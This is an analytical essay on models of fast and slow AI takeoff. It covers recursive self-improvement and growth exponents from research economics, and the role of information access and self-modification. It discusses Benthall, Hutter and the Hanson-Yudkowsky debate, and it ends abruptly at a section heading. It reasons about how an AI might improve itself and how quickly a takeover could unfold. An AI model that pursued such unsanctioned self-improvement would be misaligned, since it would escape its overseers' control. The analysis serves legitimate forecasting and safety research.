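# Information access and self-modification in models of fast and slow AI takeoff

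## What takeoff models are and the two assumptions they rest on

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far above it. A takeoff model describes how long that period lasts and how AI ability grows during it. Some models are stories in which one event leads to the next. Others are equations borrowed from the economics of research, with parameters that people try to estimate from data. Nearly all of them include a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it makes AI ability grow faster and faster, they call the result an intelligence explosion.

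The modeled speed of the loop depends largely on two assumptions. One is about information access, or what the system can learn from. The other is about self-modification, or which parts of itself or its successor the system can change, and how quickly. Both are easy to miss in the mathematical models because they are represented by a couple of exponents.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

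Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably". They yield one improvement, but the claim that the process repeats is only implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out. Even if the process does repeat, the premises don't determine how long each round takes.

Suppose every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, and the first round takes a year. If every later round also takes a year, ability grows by 10% a year, like money at compound interest. If each round takes 10% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements have gone, ability rises in a straight line, and after fifty years the machines are only six times as good as the first. If each round takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years. Every machine designs a better one in all three cases, as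 Good said it could, but the time between improvements shrinks only in the third.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the same objection as economists, that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input to the loop runs short. Ideas do seem to become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required substantially more research labour over time. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which does not produce the same gain a second time.

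A decent reply for Good is that the workforce grows as the problems get harder. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Good's argument therefore still holds if AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of the work. That premise is empirical and doesn't follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

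### Fast and slow takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves rapid economic growth.

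Daniel Kokotajlo, who compared these definitions for the research project AI Impacts, checked whether growth had ever been faster than "slow" in Christiano's sense. He looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records for that period are sparse. On this measure, a fast takeoff would be the first such jump in five thousand years. That is some reason to expect a slow takeoff, although two or three data points from the Stone and Bronze Ages are weak evidence.

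The two definitions can classify the same events in opposite ways. Suppose AI systems with obvious gaps in their abilities spread through the economy, and world output doubles over four years. Then one laboratory closes the gaps, and its system goes from human level to far beyond it in three days. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's. Or suppose AI takes thirty years to go from human level to far above it, while regulators keep it out of most of the economy and output grows at 3% a year. When the regulators lift the restrictions, output doubles in twelve months. This takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

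The definitions can give different results because they measure different things. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effects on some part of the world grow. Deployment decisions affect impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff. Davidson also warns against confusing a fast takeoff with a sudden one, because a takeoff could be continuous, with no jumps, and still finish in under a year.

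Below, "fast takeoff" means a takeoff that lasts minutes to months, and "slow takeoff" means one that lasts years to decades, except where the text discusses an author's own definition. Authors also define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues use it for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for ability that reaches infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as people or chips.

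### Bostrom's equation and the growth exponent

Bostrom put the question of speed into one line:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during a takeoff, at first because near-human AI would attract money and people, and later because the AI itself would do most of the work. He thought recalcitrance might well be low. For instance, a system that could read the whole internet might gain a great deal with little effort. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

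As it stands the equation is true by definition, and neither quantity has a unit, which is why Sebastian Benthall later recast it for the narrower case of systems that make predictions. It does become a growth law once someone says how the two quantities change. Suppose the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its ability, A. With constant recalcitrance, the rate of improvement is proportional to A, which is compound growth. If recalcitrance rises in step with ability, the two cancel and ability grows in a straight line. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than compound. One formula covers all of these cases:

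dA/dt = k × A^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which ability increases, k is a constant that sets the speed, and p is the growth exponent. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)) when p is not 1, and the exponential e^t when p = 1.

| Growth exponent | A at time 0.5 | A at time 0.9 | A at time 0.99 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | grows ever more slowly in percentage terms |
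| p = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | grows at a constant percentage rate |
| p = 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | reaches infinity at time 1 |

At time 0.5 the three curves are still close together. At time 0.9 the value for p = 2 is about four times the value for p = 1. The p = 2 curve goes to infinity at time 1, so the two can't be compared from then on.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. The predicted infinity is useful because it marks a date before which something the model leaves out must take over, such as a ceiling on what the available training data can teach. The infinity also results partly from the choice of formula. If the growth rate is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. If the rate is A times the logarithm of A instead, growth still outpaces every exponential but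 does not reach infinity in finite time. The same holds if each turn of the loop has some minimum length, or generation time.

The exponent p also depends on how we measure ability, A. Chess Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying strength. A program whose Elo rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially in that strength, so the same history gives p = 0 on the Elo scale and p = 1 on the strength scale. A claim about p therefore means little unless its author defines A.

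### Deriving the exponent from the economics of research

One way to give A a meaning, and p a value, comes from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed an equation for how research produces new technology. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does per unit of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is.

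The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research work can proceed in parallel. It is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ = 0.6, for example, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the technology improves. If β = 0.5, doubling the technology's efficiency multiplies the absolute rate of progress by only 1.4, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 30%.

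With a fixed number of human researchers, as in ordinary research, L is constant and A appears only once on the right-hand side. The growth exponent is then p = 1 − β = 0.5, so progress slows in percentage terms.

Now let AI do the research. The quantity of AI labour is the computing power that runs it, C, multiplied by software efficiency:

L = C × A

A doubling of software efficiency now doubles the workforce as well. Putting this expression into Jones's equation gives:

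dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So p = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the example, up from 0.5. The number of chips and the difficulty of finding ideas are unchanged. The exponent has risen because the research now produces its own labour force.

The same condition can be stated using the return to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Dividing Jones's equation by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to L^λ / A^β. If L doubles, A can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β) before the growth rate falls back to where it was. With r = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, doubling research labour produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency, or a factor of about 2.3. On the same chips, that means 2.3 times as much AI labour, which is more than the doubling that produced it. As long as β is positive, λ − β is above 0 exactly when λ/β is above 1,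 so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

An r of 1.2 is a plausible value for illustration. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. These estimates, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data, are quite uncertain.

But crossing the threshold does not guarantee a fast takeoff. With p = 1.1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about seven and a half years. If a takeoff required a gain of that size, it would be slow by duration, even though the curve reaches infinity in finite time. It would also be hard to distinguish from exponential growth early on. In the units of the table above, the curve for p = 1.1 is at 2.6 at time 0.9, compared with 2.5 for a plain exponential. By time 5 the values are 1,024 and 148.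 The value of r determines which side of the threshold growth falls on, while the gap between λ and β, which is p − 1, determines how sharply growth accelerates.

Writers use the letters inconsistently, and one difference can lead readers to misjudge timing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the growth exponent itself, so its r would be 1.1 where most of the literature has 1.2. The threshold is 1 under both conventions, so readers can miss the difference. With k = 1, a reader who took 1.2 for the exponent would put the infinity at time 5 instead of time 10. Elsewhere, only the letters differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses γ for the exponent and keeps r for λ/β. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses φ in place of 1 − β, so the condition for an explosion, when AI labour can readily substitute for experiments,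 becomes φ + λ > 1.

A more serious objection to the step L = C × A is that it treats many weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The step also assumes that AI performs every research task. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that the result is a model of exploding labour and shows little directly about intelligence, but defends it as something of a lower bound, because a system that could also make itself more intelligent would presumably do at least as well. This defence works only if the AI can already perform every research task.

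### Where information access and self-modification enter

Information access covers three sources of knowledge: stored data, experiments, and feedback from the world. Stored data includes the text of the internet and the records of past training runs. In an experiment, a system might train a small model with a modified method and measure whether it does better. Feedback from the world, such as the growth of a cell culture or the behaviour of customers, arrives at a pace the system may not control. Some definitions of slow takeoff already refer to such feedback. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page of the online forum LessWrong, describes a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades, and gives the AI's reliance on feedback from experience as one possible reason.

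An AI system can modify itself at four layers. The outermost is the software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The second is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. The third is the training process, which a system can change only by producing a successor. The last is the chips on which everything runs.

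In Bostrom's equation self-modification acts mainly through optimization power, since a system that can't alter itself adds nothing to the effort of improving it. A shortage of information acts through recalcitrance. The economists' version allows a more exact answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when

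(direct effect of efficiency on research) + (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

In the example, the direct effect is 1 − β = 0.5, and the effect of capability on research is λ = 0.6. The simple model sets the effect of efficiency on capability to 1. The sum is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, the same p as before.

Stored data affects the last of those terms, because better algorithms produce a more capable model only if there is enough data to train it on. If a shortage of data cut the term from 1 to 0.8, the sum would be 0.98, and the acceleration would die out. Experiments affect the middle term, because more capable AI researchers make more progress only if they have the computing power to test their ideas. Cutting that term from 0.6 to 0.48 would lower the sum by the same amount. If the return to research, r, is 1.2, any one term in the second loop can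 therefore fall by about a sixth before the acceleration dies out. If r were 1.9, the term could fall much further.

Feedback from the world affects both terms and which abilities grow. Chan and colleagues observe that AI agents doing AI research can quickly test whether a change helped, whereas progress in a field like biology may have to wait for results that are slower, noisier or more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI software, from the broad ones on which most economic effects depend. The loop can continue with narrow capabilities alone, so a model can show a fast takeoff in A while ability in slower fields lags well behind.

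Self-modification enters through L = C × A. Changes to the harness, the weights or the training process raise A on existing chips, and a model that allows only these changes describes a software intelligence explosion. If the system can't make such changes, or people make them all, L stays a human workforce and p stays at 0.5. Better chips raise C. In the example, a single doubling of C gives a one-time speedup in research by a factor of 1.5. If C grew with A, however, the exponent would rise. A stock of chips that grew as the square root of software efficiency would raise p from 1.1 to 1.4. The equation includes no delay, so a new chip factory takes effect as soon as a rewritten line of code. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because companies can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

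## Whether a system can predict better by changing only itself

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that an AI system cut off from the world could not reach superhuman ability just by rewriting its own code, because a system gets better at predicting the world mainly by receiving data from it. If a system could do this, its access to information would hardly affect takeoff. Benthall was answering Bostrom, who divided optimization power by recalcitrance to get the rate of improvement. Bostrom judged recalcitrance informally, while Benthall tried to work it out for one ability, prediction, from the mathematics of statistical inference.

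### Benthall's argument

To become more intelligent in a field, a system must, among other things, get better at predicting in it. Hacking depends partly on predicting how computer networks will respond, and persuasion on predicting how people will. In AI research, a system has to predict which changes will make its successor better. Benthall reasons that if a system can't easily improve its predictions by changing only itself, it can't set off an intelligence explosion on its own. A system that tries changes at random, as evolution does, instead of predicting which will work still depends on data, because the results of its trials are data.

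Benthall then describes an ideal predictor using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the predictor's probability for a hypothesis H before it receives the data D. P(D|H) is how probable the data would be if H were true, and P(D) is how probable they are averaged across all the hypotheses. The result, P(H|D), is the updated probability of H.

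Suppose an AI system tests whether a change to its training method is an improvement, starting with a prior of 0.2 that it is. A real improvement would show a gain in 80% of test runs, while a useless change would show one by luck in 30%. If a test run shows a gain, the probability that the change is an improvement rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4.

Suppose the change really is an improvement, so that a higher probability would be a better prediction. If the system had been using a rough approximation, it could calculate more exactly, but no calculation from these inputs can improve on the exact answer of 0.4. Calculating faster would only get it to 0.4 sooner. Starting from a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would give 0.73, but without evidence that 0.2 was too low, the system has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. If it repeated the test, a second gain would raise the probability to 0.64, and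 a third to 0.83.

These are the four ways to improve that Benthall considers.

| Factor | What bounds it | How far self-modification can move it, according to Benthall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of calculation | A perfect Bayesian update | Up to the perfect update |
| Speed | The hardware | Up to the fastest the hardware allows |
| Prior | The true prior | Not at all, since a system without data has no intelligent way to choose a better one |
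| Data | Nothing | Unknown, since it depends on the system's surroundings |

Benthall concludes that a system can't achieve an intelligence explosion through better algorithms alone, and would first need faster hardware and better data. If those become harder to find as the system improves, he considers the chance of an explosion negligible. So he suggests that the people who regulate computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than the people who design algorithms. The paper's subtitle is "Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument", but he calls his case "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

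### What happens if recalcitrance rises

Benthall also compares two versions of Bostrom's equation. In both, optimization power has one part proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and a fixed part from outside sources such as human researchers. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but its growth eventually becomes linear if recalcitrance rises linearly with I.

For example, if the rate is (2I + 1)/(I + 1), where the denominator is recalcitrance, it rises from 1.5 at I = 1 to about 2 at I = 100 and never exceeds 2. If recalcitrance instead stays at 2, its value when I = 1, the rate rises from 1.5 to 100.5 over the same range. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which recalcitrance rises with the square root of I.

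| Recalcitrance | Rate at I = 1 | Rate at I = 100 | Time to go from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.5 | 100.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 × √I | 1.5 | 10.1 | 17.2 |
| I + 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 50.6 |

The curves start close together, as they do with different growth exponents. Going from 1 to 2 takes 0.51 units of time with fixed recalcitrance and 0.63 with a recalcitrance of I + 1.

Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system would find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. He wrongly adds that Bostrom does not mention this possibility. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, lists several cases in which Bostrom expects diminishing returns, including nutrition, drugs that improve thinking, and eventually brain emulation. Bostrom was more optimistic about AI, though he found the recalcitrance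 of its algorithms hard to judge.

The guide also sets out the steps that Bostrom's conclusion requires. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself and the point where it becomes superintelligent. Benthall's model shows how much the conclusion depends on that step, but doesn't show that the step is false. His model produces linear growth only if recalcitrance rises roughly in proportion to intelligence in the range just above human level. There is reason to expect some rise, because the easy improvements are made first, but this doesn't establish how steep it will be.

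Even linear growth can produce a fast takeoff, because the model doesn't specify a unit of time. The slowest case in the table takes a little over four years if one unit is a month, but about seven weeks if one unit is a day.

### Growth that is linear on one scale and exponential on another

Whether growth counts as linear also depends on how one measures intelligence. In chess, for example, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten (ignoring draws). A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating its original version grow exponentially, by 78% a year, and reach 1,000 to 1 after twelve years.

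*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports that some papers describe progress in chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, although the same record could also be called exponential. A change of scale can also make accelerating progress appear to slow down. For example, t^10 gets steeper over time, but its logarithm, 10 × log(t), gets flatter.

Benthall's linear curve and Bostrom's exponential one could describe the same history on different scales. If I grows as 2t, then e^I grows as e^(2t), and Benthall's paper gives no basis for deciding whether I or e^I is "intelligence".

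Prediction is especially hard to put on a single scale. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked whether a computer that does twice as many calculations in the same time is twice as smart, or only smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead. Small errors in weather measurements grow exponentially. If they double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days to the forecast, and cutting it a thousandfold adds about twenty. The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether it is measured by precision or by the length of the forecast.

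Whether performance has a ceiling can depend on how it is measured. A system that goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains nine percentage points and then less than one, and it can never exceed 100%. But its average number of tasks per mistake goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gave a similar example, a chess program whose intelligence, I, climbs steadily to 1, the score for perfect play. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same climb goes to infinity. Hutter found the original scale more natural, since a program just short of perfection is only a little worse than a perfect one. But he allowed that among nearly perfect competitors, a tiny advantage might decide who wins everything.

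There are two decent ways around this. One is to define I as something like the amount of improvement work the system can do in a day, since Bostrom's model assumes that a system's contribution to its own improvement is proportional to I. We could then measure whether recalcitrance rises with I. The other is to ask when a system will first do some particular thing, such as designing a better chip than any human team can, because that date doesn't depend on the scale used for I.

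### How far away the ceilings are

No system can improve on an exact Bayesian update, as Benthall points out, but this limit only slows a system that is already near it, and practical systems are far from it. Suppose a predictor has to work out which of 100 possible causes contribute to an outcome. There are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, so a computer that checked 10^18 per second would need about 40,000 years to make one exact update.

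Real systems therefore approximate, as Benthall acknowledges, and some approximations are far better than others. A predictor with limited time and memory has to choose which hypotheses to consider and judge how well each fits a small amount of evidence. Much of what we call intelligence lies in doing this well. In Benthall's framework, all of it counts as accuracy of calculation, which might have huge room for improvement.

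Hutter illustrates the difference with two games. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to find, and a player who has it cannot improve further. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer we could build in practice can do this. Players can keep getting closer to perfect play without ever reaching it. The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position, so a player can improve for a very long time with no further information about the game.

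In logistic growth, the usual model of growth with a ceiling, the ceiling has little effect while the system is far below it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this model as its example. The percentage growth rate is k × (1 − A/K), where k is the rate with no ceiling, A is the system's current level and K is the ceiling. If human level is A = 1 and the ceiling is 1,000, growth at human level is 99.9% as fast as it would be with no ceiling, and it is still 90% as fast at A = 100. If the ceiling is 2, growth has already fallen to half speed at human level. Benthall's argument depends on a low ceiling, but he shows only that a ceiling exists.

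Nobody knows how far human intelligence is below the maximum possible. Hutter helped define a formal measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1. It averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might face, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, has the highest score. Hutter doubted that people are near the top of the scale and saw no good argument that they are, but he couldn't rule it out.

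Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, used research on human expertise to examine the question. He found limits to prediction but concluded that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He also found no good reason to think this must take long, so he regarded takeovers within days or weeks as still plausible. However, failing to find a minimum time is not evidence that the process would be quick.

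The distance to perfect reasoning may also overstate how much a particular system can improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several points short of perfect reasoning where growth might stop. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data might also lack information that people rarely put into words, so that even a very intelligent system couldn't learn certain skills. This second limit is close to what Benthall had in mind, and it could hold even if the system could still get much better at calculation.

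### Faster thinking and better thinking

Speed is an odd item in Benthall's list, because a faster predictor may give exactly the same answers. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is more intelligent. He distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and considers what happens when an agent or its environment speeds up.

If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction doesn't change, and nobody could detect the speedup without an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but it gets fewer observations for each hour of thought. A system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person could do almost three years of thinking while it waits for a one-day experiment to finish. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information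 for each decision, but eventually more than it can process. Hutter suspects that both kinds of speedup eventually stop helping.

This gives Benthall some support, since extra thinking time helps less when no new information comes in. Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion was implausible with fixed computing power, even with better algorithms, though he gave little argument for this view.

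But a takeoff might not need better predictors. Hutter recounts an argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do that work and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Even if each AI researcher predicted no better than a person, the group would still produce centuries' worth of human research in a year.

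Solomonoff's researchers need ever faster chips, so they are not the sealed-off system Benthall had in mind. Building and testing those chips must also speed up as much as the researchers' thinking does. If a factory still takes two years to build, the sequence stalls even if the researchers think faster.

### The prior and the unused data

Benthall's claim about the prior is true by definition. He uses "prior" to mean whatever a system believes before it learns from data, so anything that gave the system a good reason to change its prior would count as data.

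In practice a system may hold a lot of data that it has never used for this purpose. Suppose the system that gave its new training method a prior of 0.2 was guessing, and it then searches its own records and finds that 300 of 500 similar changes were improvements. A prior of 0.6 would now be reasonable, and the same successful test would raise the probability to 0.8 instead of 0.4. On Benthall's definitions this counts as a gain from data, even though the system used only data it already had.

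His conclusion therefore depends heavily on data, whose recalcitrance he lists as unknown. He notes that more data is not always better, since an unrepresentative sample can make a perfectly calculated prediction worse. He also says that nobody can estimate the resources needed to collect data without a model of the system's surroundings. He then supposes that collecting data takes more resources as intelligence rises, and his conclusion that an explosion is unlikely depends on this supposition.

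The internet holds far more text than a newly built system could process in a reasonable time, so such a system could improve for some time without anyone collecting more data. A store of existing data that a system has not yet used is called a data overhang, and Bostrom's example of a system that reads the whole internet relies on one. He also expected that a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware. So when Benthall concludes that a system would need data and hardware from outside, he names two things that Bostrom already assumed it could get.

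The discussion of *Superintelligence 6* includes a good reply to Bostrom. A system that can read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human-level intelligence, because its developers would have used any source of improvement they could get. Developers of large language models did much the same, training them on a large share of the public text on the internet while the models were still well below human ability in most respects.

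One possible answer is that systems below some threshold can't use text at all, so the store stays unused until a better algorithm arrives. But the algorithm's sudden arrival would then need explaining, an objection raised in the same discussion. Language models are also evidence against this answer, since fairly weak ones already learned a lot from text.

An overhang is also a one-time gain. A system that has used 1% of the available text can double its data six times before the text runs out, while one that has used half can double it only once. But a better learner might get much more out of text the system has already processed.

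## How much can be worked out from little data

If a better learner could get far more out of the same data, a shortage of new data would slow takeoff less. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a series of blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI system could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Much of their disagreement was about where ability comes from. Hanson thought it came mostly from content, the stock of facts, skills and small tricks that many people gather slowly. Yudkowsky thought it came mostly from design, or "architecture", which a few insights can change.

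### Tools, insights and content

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

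Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because the team improved its tools while the brains that designed them stayed the same. He also put more weight on single insights, meaning knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. For instance, someone who knows calculus can solve thousands of physics problems without starting from scratch on each.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko stalled. Eurisko solved problems with rules of thumb, which it could also apply to the rules themselves. For example, it changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". After a while it found no more useful changes. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight. Lenat decided that it knew too little and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible.

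Language models have since provided some support for both sides. Their usual design, the transformer, rests on a fairly small number of ideas and also works for images, sound and robot control. But the models got most of their knowledge from text that millions of people wrote. This supports Hanson's view of where ability comes from, but it weakens his case for a slow takeoff, because a developer can train a model in months on content that took centuries to accumulate. Slow accumulation limits a system only after it has absorbed what people already know.

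### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for design is the difference between people and chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Evolution produced this growth without any obvious slowdown, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky inferred that modest changes in a brain can produce enormous changes in ability, and that the returns to better brains had not fallen sharply by the time humans evolved.

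In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have some skills people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but that there is no field of science in which they beat us because they know more of the relevant content. He admits that he is reasoning from a single case.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post about the same event, Hanson replied that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. In a later conversation summarised by AI Impacts, he said that culture and language seem to have come from several modest brain improvements. He added that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates could change his view.

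Human history gives Hanson some support. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only in the last 12,000 years or so. Since then, human abilities have changed far more than human brains have. But chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to do science, so a brain apparently needs a certain design to benefit much from human culture.

A small improvement in a species' design can greatly increase the knowledge it accumulates. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction q of what its parents knew and adds one unit of new knowledge. The total then settles at 1/(1 − q), which is 2 units if q is 0.5, 10 if q is 0.9, and 100 if q is 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a species only 10% better at passing on knowledge, but after a few hundred generations it ends up with ten times as much.

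If something like this happened to our ancestors, the chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence for a sudden jump in AI. AI systems can already copy text, code and weights almost perfectly, so they can't get the same gain again. Yudkowsky could reply that there may be other thresholds, such as learning a new field from a handful of examples. That is possible, but we can't tell from one past jump whether another is ahead.

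### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about how much can be worked out from little data in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and people realise that the changes are a code. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

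Scientists develop two main theories from the first grid. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a kind of computer program called a cellular automaton. The second grid rules out the automaton theory. The third shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

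Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Detecting acceleration takes at least three frames, because two positions give a speed and a third shows whether that speed has changed.

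Even in the story, people make up for the lack of data with a huge amount of thought, with a whole civilisation spending ten years on each frame. They also gather more data before they build anything, by getting into the aliens' computer network, reading the aliens' physics papers and learning from experiments the aliens have already done.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the claim in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Webcam footage can show that apples accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract each other. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture.

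The attraction between two apples is also far too weak to see. If they weigh 0.1 kg each and are half a metre apart, gravity moves each one by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but even the corrected movement is too small for the webcam to detect.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To measure an attraction of this kind, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

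One can defend a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim. He said only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, and a mind as familiar with curved space as we are with flat space might think of it early. But then the idea would come from mathematics, and very little of it from the frames of the apple. The reasoner would still have no way to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, because both predict the same three frames. Astronomers could tell them apart partly because Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

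The history of special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, gives Yudkowsky's claim more support. Hendrik Lorentz explained experiments on light by supposing that objects shorten as they move through an invisible medium, the ether. Einstein explained the same experiments without an ether. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay from Asimov Press, points out that both theories at first explained the known data about equally well, but Einstein's proved far more fruitful. So reasoning led him to the better theory before the data could decide between the two. But he was working from decades of careful experiments, a much better starting point than three frames of video.

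### What twenty bits can buy

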